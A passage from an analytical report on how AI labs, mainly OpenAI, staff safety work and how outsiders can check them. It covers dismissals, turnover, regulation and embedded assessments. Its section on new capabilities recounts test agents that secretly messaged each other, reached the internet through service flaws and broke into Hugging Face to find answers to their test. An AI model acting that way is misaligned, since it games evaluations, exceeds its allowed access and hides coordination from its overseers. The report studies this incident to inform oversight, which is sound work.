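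Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI asked to audit the incident. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). At least two of the three therefore worked mainly on loss of control.

The three answered a week later with a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied misconduct in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see.

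Each of them posted a separate account of the reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
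- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said it had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI also praised their work and their willingness to challenge ideas. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks.

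These accounts may be compatible. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but OpenAI could still have had rules about what he could share. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, but OpenAI may not have agreed about which details were sensitive. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations, but did not specify them. To judge these accounts, an outsider would need to see the rules and the material, and to know whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs.

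Three people are only 1.5% of the roughly 200 safety staff that Kolter reported. The dismissals could matter more through their effect on colleagues. According to the letter, the dismissals had made current employees afraid to speak. That fear would especially hinder work on loss of control, because outside evaluators need staff to tell them how OpenAI's models and monitoring really behave.

Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #8* that the detailed public account of the dismissal is Aschenbrenner's own. Accounts of dismissals tend to be lopsided because the employee can tell a full story, while the company often gives a short statement and treats the rest as a confidential personnel matter.

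### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

The public record of resignations before mid-2024 has a more serious gap, because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned) or the chance to sell it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

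An employee with a large part of their savings in OpenAI shares therefore had a strong reason to leave politely. Neither a friendly farewell message nor silence from that period is more than weak evidence that the person was satisfied. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which may help explain why the only public estimate of OpenAI's staff losses came from him.

The change also makes it hard to compare years. If ten people left unhappy in both 2023 and 2025, but one spoke out in 2023 and five in 2025, public complaints would have risen fivefold. The change may explain some of the growth in public criticism since 2024, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI also grew and had more serious incidents to criticise.

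In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, lists risks from inequality and misinformation to loss of control, so the signatories were asking for freedom to speak about both present harms and future risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong.

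Confidentiality agreements are much more common than non-disparagement agreements. A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may be free to say that a company neglects safety, but not to reveal how many people work on each problem, unless the law protects that disclosure. This may be one reason people who leave tend to talk about culture and priorities rather than headcounts.

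### Normal turnover, new hires and people who stay

At least seven people with safety or ethics jobs left OpenAI between January and October 2026: Heidecke, Agarwal, Bakalar, Robinson and the three it dismissed. They are only 3.5% of a safety staff of 200. If a fifth of safety staff leave in an ordinary year, OpenAI would lose about 40 people, most of them without news coverage. The seven known departures could therefore be part of an exodus or of an unusually quiet year. Kokotajlo's estimate is more informative because it includes the size of the group that the departing staff belonged to.

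However, the seven were not a random sample. Heidecke and Agarwal had led safety teams, and a company may find it harder to replace a leader than several junior researchers. Their departures could weaken safety work even if overall turnover was low.

News reports also cover departures more thoroughly than hires. If OpenAI lost 40 safety staff in a year and hired 60, it would have gained 20, but a reader might see only a series of resignations. New hires may take time to become as useful as the people they replace, and they may work on different problems. To find out how turnover affected the balance between work on present harms and work on future risks, an outsider would need to know how many people joined and left each.

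Robinson described himself as one of the longest-serving employees at OpenAI after only three and a half years. OpenAI has grown so fast that most people there would be recent arrivals even if nobody had ever resigned, so his description does not by itself show that most of his earlier colleagues had left.

Some safety staff who leave one lab join another. Leike, Hitzig and Andrea Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro went from Anthropic to OpenAI. According to Obsolete, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and then to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led Safety Systems, joined the same startup. A count of every departure would record Schulman as two losses, although he could have worked on safety at each company.

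Safety teams can also lose staff through reassignment. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness to research on AI reasoning, without a public announcement. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had five staff members besides Altman when it was created in May 2024. By April 2025 only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs. Of the other three, Schulman and Weng had left, but Mądry was still an employee, so a list of resignations would not include him.

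The people who stay are the hardest to learn about. A researcher who thinks OpenAI handles safety well has little reason to write an essay about it, and one who disagrees may stay in the hope of changing something. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues had been too busy to consider such changes. If the October dismissals have made current staff more cautious, fewer of them will complain in public, and outsiders could mistake the drop in complaints for an improvement.

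## What moves the balance between present and future work?

The clearest shifts of staff toward safety in 2026 followed accidents. After its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it did not say how many. Lawsuits over harm to users changed products more visibly than staffing. At least six explanations for how labs divide their safety staff are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

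| Explanation | Staffing change it predicts |
|---|---|
| Customer demand | More staff on problems that buyers notice, mostly present harms |
| Lawsuits and public scandal | More staff on whichever harm made the news, usually a present one |
| Regulation | More staff on whatever the law requires companies to test or document |
| New model capabilities | More staff on future risks as models improve |
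| Leaders' beliefs | Different balances at labs that face the same market and laws |
| Cost-cutting before a share sale | Fewer safety staff, especially where the work brings in no revenue |

### Which safety research pays for itself?

In their 2024 study, Delaney and colleagues also analysed why a company would fund each of the 11 kinds of safety research they had counted. They considered whether the research might improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its AI more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders, partly because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between research areas. They also thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

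Companies have three reasons to fund research on human feedback: it makes chatbots less likely to offend people, less likely to produce text that a law might prohibit, and much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that already worked over those that needed years of research, such as debate. Companies also have a commercial reason to work on robustness, since they can't sell a surgical robot or a driverless car that fails in unusual situations.

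Companies have little incentive to study model organisms, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. This work may alarm the public and give legislators a reason to act. It also creates evidence that the company knew its products could be unsafe, which could count against it in a negligence case. Companies also have little incentive to pursue "safety by design", which includes attempts to build AI with mathematical proofs of safety. This research gets little public attention, is too undeveloped for a law to require, and might produce less capable systems.

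Incentives can also distort the research that companies do pay for. A company benefits when its models pass safety evaluations, so it has a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and charities to support work on evaluations, regardless of how much of it the companies did themselves.

| Research area | Prediction in 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
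| Human feedback | Stays a large area | Still a standard part of training |
| Interpretability | No decline | Continued, with more practical tools at Google |
| Control | Some growth, if outside researchers showed that it worked | OpenAI listed oversight and control among its safety teams |
| Honesty | Some growth, if results were promising | OpenAI trains models to be more honest about their actions and limits |
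| Power-seeking | Growth if models began to show it | OpenAI's agents gathered credentials and access in 2026, and it now trains models to stay within their permissions |
| Model organisms | Unattractive, though Anthropic might continue | Anthropic continued |
| Interactions between AI systems | No strong shift | OpenAI began training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents |
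| Safety by design | No strong shift | No clear sign of growth |

Most of these predictions held up, but the test is loose. Several predictions were conditional, and the last column combines teams, training methods and publications because nobody appears to have repeated the original count of papers.

Delaney and colleagues were most clearly wrong about interactions between AI systems. They expected companies to have little incentive to study them, because it is hard to assign blame when systems from several developers cause an accident together. That difficulty did not arise in the attack on Hugging Face, where all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

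The analysis covers only research on large-scale risks, but it implies that work on future risks is easiest to fund when it also improves a current product. Commercial pressure might therefore increase work coded "both" instead of simply moving staff to present harms. Google DeepMind's Deep Alignment group fits this pattern because it looks for methods that help current Gemini models as well as later ones.

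### Customer demand

Training with human feedback is the best example of customer demand shifting the balance. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, and it became the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count.

Anthropic's case is harder to interpret, although the company probably advertises safety more than any other lab. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic says its legal form is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. It adds that a trust, run by people with no financial interest in the company, will be able to elect most of its directors. Some businesses may choose Claude for such reasons, but others may choose it because it writes good code. Even buyers who care about safety probably worry more about leaked data, or an agent that deletes their files, than about biological weapons, so their demand would mostly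 support work on present harms.

Customer demand does not always favor work on present harms. Many Grok users wanted its tool for undressing people in photos, and they often used it on photos of other people. Customers have little reason to pay to protect third parties, whether from sexual deepfakes today or an engineered disease later.

### Lawsuits and public scandal

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. A judge had already let most of the claims in a similar case against Character.AI proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output.

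OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts several years before he started using it.

Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, which blamed ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions. In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that they subpoenaed documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, and activities involving minors and older people. Florida separately sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had knowingly marketed ChatGPT to children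 without adequately addressing safety concerns, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

OpenAI's response is easier to see in its products than in its staffing. In October 2025 it said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's answers. It later told the states it had strengthened protections for younger and vulnerable users. But outside experts aren't counted as employees, and a subpoena may create more work for lawyers than for safety staff. Andrea Vallone, whose team led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis, left at the end of the year, soon after the seven lawsuits.

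xAI provides better evidence that scandal affects hiring, because it advertised for engineers to detect abuse and threats to children after Grok's sexual images became news. OpenAI's head of ethics is a small case against. Chloé Bakalar left about two months after the subpoena, and OpenAI responded that ethics did not belong to one person or team, which doesn't sound like a company in a hurry to fill the post.

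### Regulation

There is some evidence that laws affect what companies research. According to Delaney and colleagues, unlearning first attracted interest because EU data protection law gives people a right to have information about them erased. A developer that can remove one person's data from a finished model may not have to retrain it. The law therefore encouraged work on a present harm, loss of privacy, and researchers later applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge about biology.

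Control research is evidence against regulation being the main influence on the balance between present and future work. Delaney and colleagues knew of no existing or planned law specifically about control, but OpenAI had staff working on it by 2026, and Google had built monitors for its internal AI agents.

Neither case shows how many people a law causes a company to hire. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI to evaluate their models, so it might lead them to employ more testers. Developers may also want to design the tests themselves so they can influence what regulators accept. But a company can produce a safety document with very few people. xAI had only two or three safety staff when it published a risk management framework.

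### New model capabilities

The breach at Hugging Face is the main case for this explanation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with weaker safeguards than in the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test.

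Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the intrusion was "clearly unethical".

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's president wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks (Brockman, *The Defender's Window*).

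Besides redirecting staff, OpenAI changed how it trains and supervises its models:

- it is expanding the use of training rewards for models that stop safely when a task is broken or impossible
- it is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents
- it is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a run

Most of this is work on future risks, as the explanation predicts. But the models had shown the relevant capabilities well before OpenAI moved any staff. An agent left the first message on 12 May, another reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The larger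 response came after the agents attacked another company. This fits David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI improves its safeguards only after something has gone wrong.

An earlier case also counts against the explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in 2024, although its models were improving then too.

### Leaders' beliefs

Leaders' beliefs can affect what researchers work on, even when customers might prefer something else. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on this. It gives the work lower priority because he and his colleagues feel more urgency about self-improving AI and automated alignment research. He also thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

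Anthropic may be another example. Delaney and colleagues suggested that its values and history, rather than ordinary commercial incentives, might explain why it produced most of the interpretability papers they found. Its researchers also pioneered model organisms, even though these looked like a bad investment in the incentives analysis.

Ilya Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, but it still ran short of compute, so one leader's conviction was not enough to secure the resources it needed.

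The belief that very powerful AI is near can also affect staffing in more than one way, since it could justify hiring more people to build such systems and more people to control them. Pachocki is worried about AI that improves itself, but he writes that OpenAI directs its research toward building it because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that progress in alignment has usually been closely tied to progress in AI generally, so it may be hard to tell whether some employees are working on building AI or controlling it.

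### Cost-cutting before a share sale

OpenAI was preparing to go public when, according to the Financial Times, it split up its Preparedness team. TNW reports that the company called the change streamlining. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and OpenAI closed Sora, its video app. A team that tests for catastrophic risks earns no revenue, so it could also look like a distraction from the core business.

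However, nobody appears to have lost a job when OpenAI divided the team's work, so the change probably saved little money. In the following weeks the company also accepted long training delays and a large monitoring cost, which would be odd for a firm trying to spend less on safety, though the delays may have been unavoidable after the breach.

The departures of senior staff that summer also don't fit well with a plan to save money on safety, because the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and a former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, left at around the same time as the heads of ethics and safety. One source told Axios that Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic among business customers, and another described the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A new focus on business customers could still leave fewer people working on problems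 that no customer asks about.

A share sale might lead OpenAI to do more work on present harms. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI as it was preparing to sell shares. Investors may want the company to reduce its legal risks before they buy, and the known ones mostly involve people who already use ChatGPT.

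### What the breach could have caused

OpenAI made several safety decisions in July and August 2026, close enough together that a reader could easily assume each led to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 11 July | OpenAI puts its safety teams under a research executive |
| 19 to 21 July | It detects the agents' activity, connects it to Hugging Face and announces its involvement |
| End of July | It divides the Preparedness team's work, according to the Financial Times |
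| 7 August | It determines that its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | It announces stricter safeguards and a pause in some training |

The first decision was almost certainly not a response to the breach. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported the merger more than a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The memo Zeff saw gave a different reason, the faster pace of training and releases. Some employees already knew agents had been misbehaving, and the security team had opened an incident on 5 July. But OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board.

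The Preparedness decision came after the breach, so the breach could have caused it. But managers may have planned the change for weeks as part of the July merger, or they may have wanted a simpler company before the share sale. TNW notes that the order of events does not prove a connection.

OpenAI gave dates and reasons for some of the August measures, which makes them easier to explain. It stopped running its most advanced models in certain research systems immediately after the breach, so the 7 August finding about Astra cannot have been the cause. It had already said in July that it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". The finding did lead OpenAI to start requiring monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. This is probably the best evidence that a new capability can change a lab's safety work without an accident, although the breach may have made OpenAI respond more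 cautiously to the finding.

The two-week training pause is harder to attribute to a single cause, because OpenAI cited both the breach and Astra. The company also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has a reason to say this, since planned improvements look better than emergency repairs.

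Plans written before 19 July would show which changes OpenAI had already intended to make. Researchers could also compare OpenAI with a lab that had similar models but no breach. Anthropic would be a poor choice because its models had also escaped from outside tests.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru and other critics argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people AI harms now. In 2023 Gebru and three of her co-authors on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* made this argument in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought a focus on hypothetical superintelligence obscured the responsibility of the companies building and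 selling AI.

If this argument applies to the labs, staff or money for present harms should fall when leaders become more worried about catastrophe. There could also be an indirect effect if legislators who focus on extreme risks neglect discrimination or fraud, which might give companies less reason to hire people to work on those problems.

A common reply is that much safety work helps with both present harms and future risks. The Hugging Face breach is a good example. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI had not applied these customer protections to the test. If it had, work done for present users would have reduced a loss-of-control risk. Interpretability can also serve both purposes. Delaney and colleagues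 describe an Anthropic study that located concepts such as bias, deception and power-seeking inside the same model.

This reply covers only part of the work, though. Alignment research can't replace an analyst who investigates fraud, or a researcher who checks whether a hiring tool discriminates. A lab with money for one more employee still has to choose between present and future work. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". The first criterion favours work on catastrophes and the second often favours work on present harms, so the balance depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to each.

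Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

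Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence against the claim that such headlines make the public forget about present harms, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about AI companies because it measured concern, not staffing. People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a lab that spends a salary on one hire cannot spend it on another. The closures at Microsoft and Meta are more relevant to staffing, and they showed no sign of a transfer to work on catastrophic risks.

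## How can outsiders check what the labs say?

No law, pledge or outside audit requires the leading AI labs to publish how they divide their safety staff between present harms and future risks. The European Union's code for developers of the most capable models comes closest, because it covers staff, money and compute. But it deals almost entirely with large-scale dangers, and a company can follow it without publishing any staff numbers.

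| Instrument | What it requires about staff or resources | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Clear responsibilities, with enough staff, money and compute | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | A description of internal governance | The state's Attorney General | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | A safety framework |
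| Seoul commitments | "Sufficient resources" | Nobody | Whatever the company decides to publish |
| AI Safety Index | Staff numbers for each technical team, if the company wants to give them | Nobody checks the numbers | Survey answers and grades |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Nothing | Four outside organisations | Reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |

### The EU Code of Practice

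The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing and following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

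The safety chapter focuses on four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; major cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most of the staff it affects therefore work on future risks. A company could dismiss everyone who works on discrimination or users in distress without violating it.

Companies that sign the code have to allocate responsibility for systemic risks at several levels of the company, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They must also give the people responsible suitable resources, including staff, money, information and compute. The code sets no minimum for these resources, so each company first decides what is suitable, though the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and fine them.

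The public sees much less than the AI Office does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies must publish summaries with "high-level descriptions" of their risk assessments and safeguards. Companies need to publish these only when doing so would help reduce risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, so the AI Office could investigate a reorganisation long after the people involved had left.

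A company that wanted to keep its staff numbers private could cite the code's principle of proportionality, under which the level of detail in a company's documents should match the size of the risk. The company could argue that headcounts are more detail than necessary.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of how a lab can comply without revealing how it divides its safety staff. The company uses this one public document for both the EU code and California's law. A section called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management" makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible for the EU. It gives no figures for staff, budget or compute. The document's only statement about how OpenAI allocates resources concerns information security, where the company takes "a risk-based approach".

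The framework also lists who may propose changes to it, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness. The list shows that both posts existed when OpenAI wrote the document, but not how many people worked under either. The document is only a public summary, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office more.

### California and New York

California's governor approved California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by a law firm, lists four main duties for developers of the most advanced models:

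- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk
- publish a report before releasing a new frontier model
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. So, like the EU code, it has little to do with staff who work on present harms. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance, but a lab with 40 people testing for dangerous capabilities could publish the same description as a lab with four. The assessments sent to the state might include more detail, but the law exempts them from public-records requests.

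California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). This may discourage companies from volunteering staff numbers. A lab that wrote "40 people test our models" and then let half of them go could have to explain itself, a risk it could avoid by giving no number.

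New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. As of December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It does not require them to publish staff numbers either.

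### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to managing severe risks, and to be open about how they did this. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to its benefit to society.

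The commitments are voluntary, and no organisation has the job of checking them. Each company also decides what "sufficient" means, so the standard is easy to meet. xAI signed the commitments, and for most of 2025 it had only two or three safety staff.

A company can report on its progress by describing its methods. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained that it combines threat modelling, outside expert reviews and red teaming to find the worst a model could do. It then scores each risk before and after adding safeguards. Readers can learn a good deal about the process from this description, but not how many people carry it out.

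Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Companies could likewise weaken or drop a staffing promise that has no legal force.

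### Can employees reveal the numbers?

Employees often know roughly how many of their colleagues work on each problem, so laws that protect whistleblowers could bring out information that companies don't have to publish. The protection is narrower than it may sound, however.

Under SB 53, developers cannot adopt or enforce a rule, policy or contract that stops employees from disclosing violations of the law or activities that pose a catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is such a violation or risk. The employee may go to the Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager or an authorised investigator, but the list does not include reporters. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk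 of critical safety incidents.

Suppose an engineer at a lab learns that its biological-risk team has shrunk from 12 people to three. SB 53 would probably protect the engineer for reporting this if the cut left a dangerous model without proper tests or broke a promise in the lab's published framework. But if the lab never promised a team of any size, the engineer would have to argue that the cut itself created a catastrophic danger. The law would offer little help to a colleague who saw the same cut on a team for distressed users, since the harm isn't catastrophic as the law defines it.

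In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but welcomes its secure channel for reporting concerns and its requirement that employers post employees' rights in the workplace. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

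Some companies have their own whistleblowing policies. OpenAI tells employees that they may report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General, and runs a hotline for anonymous complaints. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI company. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

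A good written policy does not guarantee that a company will treat people who speak up well. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 exposed the risks of self-policing (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The case also shows a gap in California's SB 53. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and the law probably does not protect disclosures to METR because it is a private research group.

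### The AI Safety Index

Of these instruments, only the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has included a request for staff numbers by team. Published in July, it grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Two of the categories, "current harms" and "existential safety", roughly match the division between present harms and future risks.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Completed the survey? |
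|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

No company got a higher grade for existential safety than for current harms, but the grades don't show that the companies have more staff on present harms. Nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a lab could put nine-tenths of its safety staff on that problem and still get a D. The seven reviewers also graded against absolute standards, and several of them have long worried about extreme risks.

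The survey is meant to fill gaps in the public evidence on subjects such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Only Z.ai gave a staff number, yet Anthropic and OpenAI received the two highest scores, so a company can take part and score well without disclosing staff numbers.

The Future of Life Institute's index can't verify a staffing number if a company gives one, because it relied on public material and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 rather than payroll records. Its finding that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI has the same weakness. xAI hadn't answered the survey, though former employees had said much the same.

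The institute could get better answers if it lowered a company's grade for leaving the staffing question blank. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and more than half of them now take part. They seem to care enough about their grades for a penalty to have some effect. But a company that expected a bad grade anyway could stop answering the survey.

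### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI on 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI announced the first assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

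Staffing is not within the scope of any of the four assessments.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the quality of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
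| Goodfire | What the internal computations of a model show during training |

All four subjects mainly concern loss of control. None of the assessors will examine how OpenAI handles fraud, discrimination or distressed users. Transluce researches child safety elsewhere, but not in its OpenAI pilot.

#### Access and interviews

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive: versions of a model saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the staff responsible. Each assessor's access depends on its assessment. Apollo Research has the largest known team, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

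Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

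Interviews would be the most useful source on staffing, but OpenAI restricts them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

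OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to walk it back quietly. By 4 December Apollo had complained too. Its head of research said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

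#### Attestation and publication

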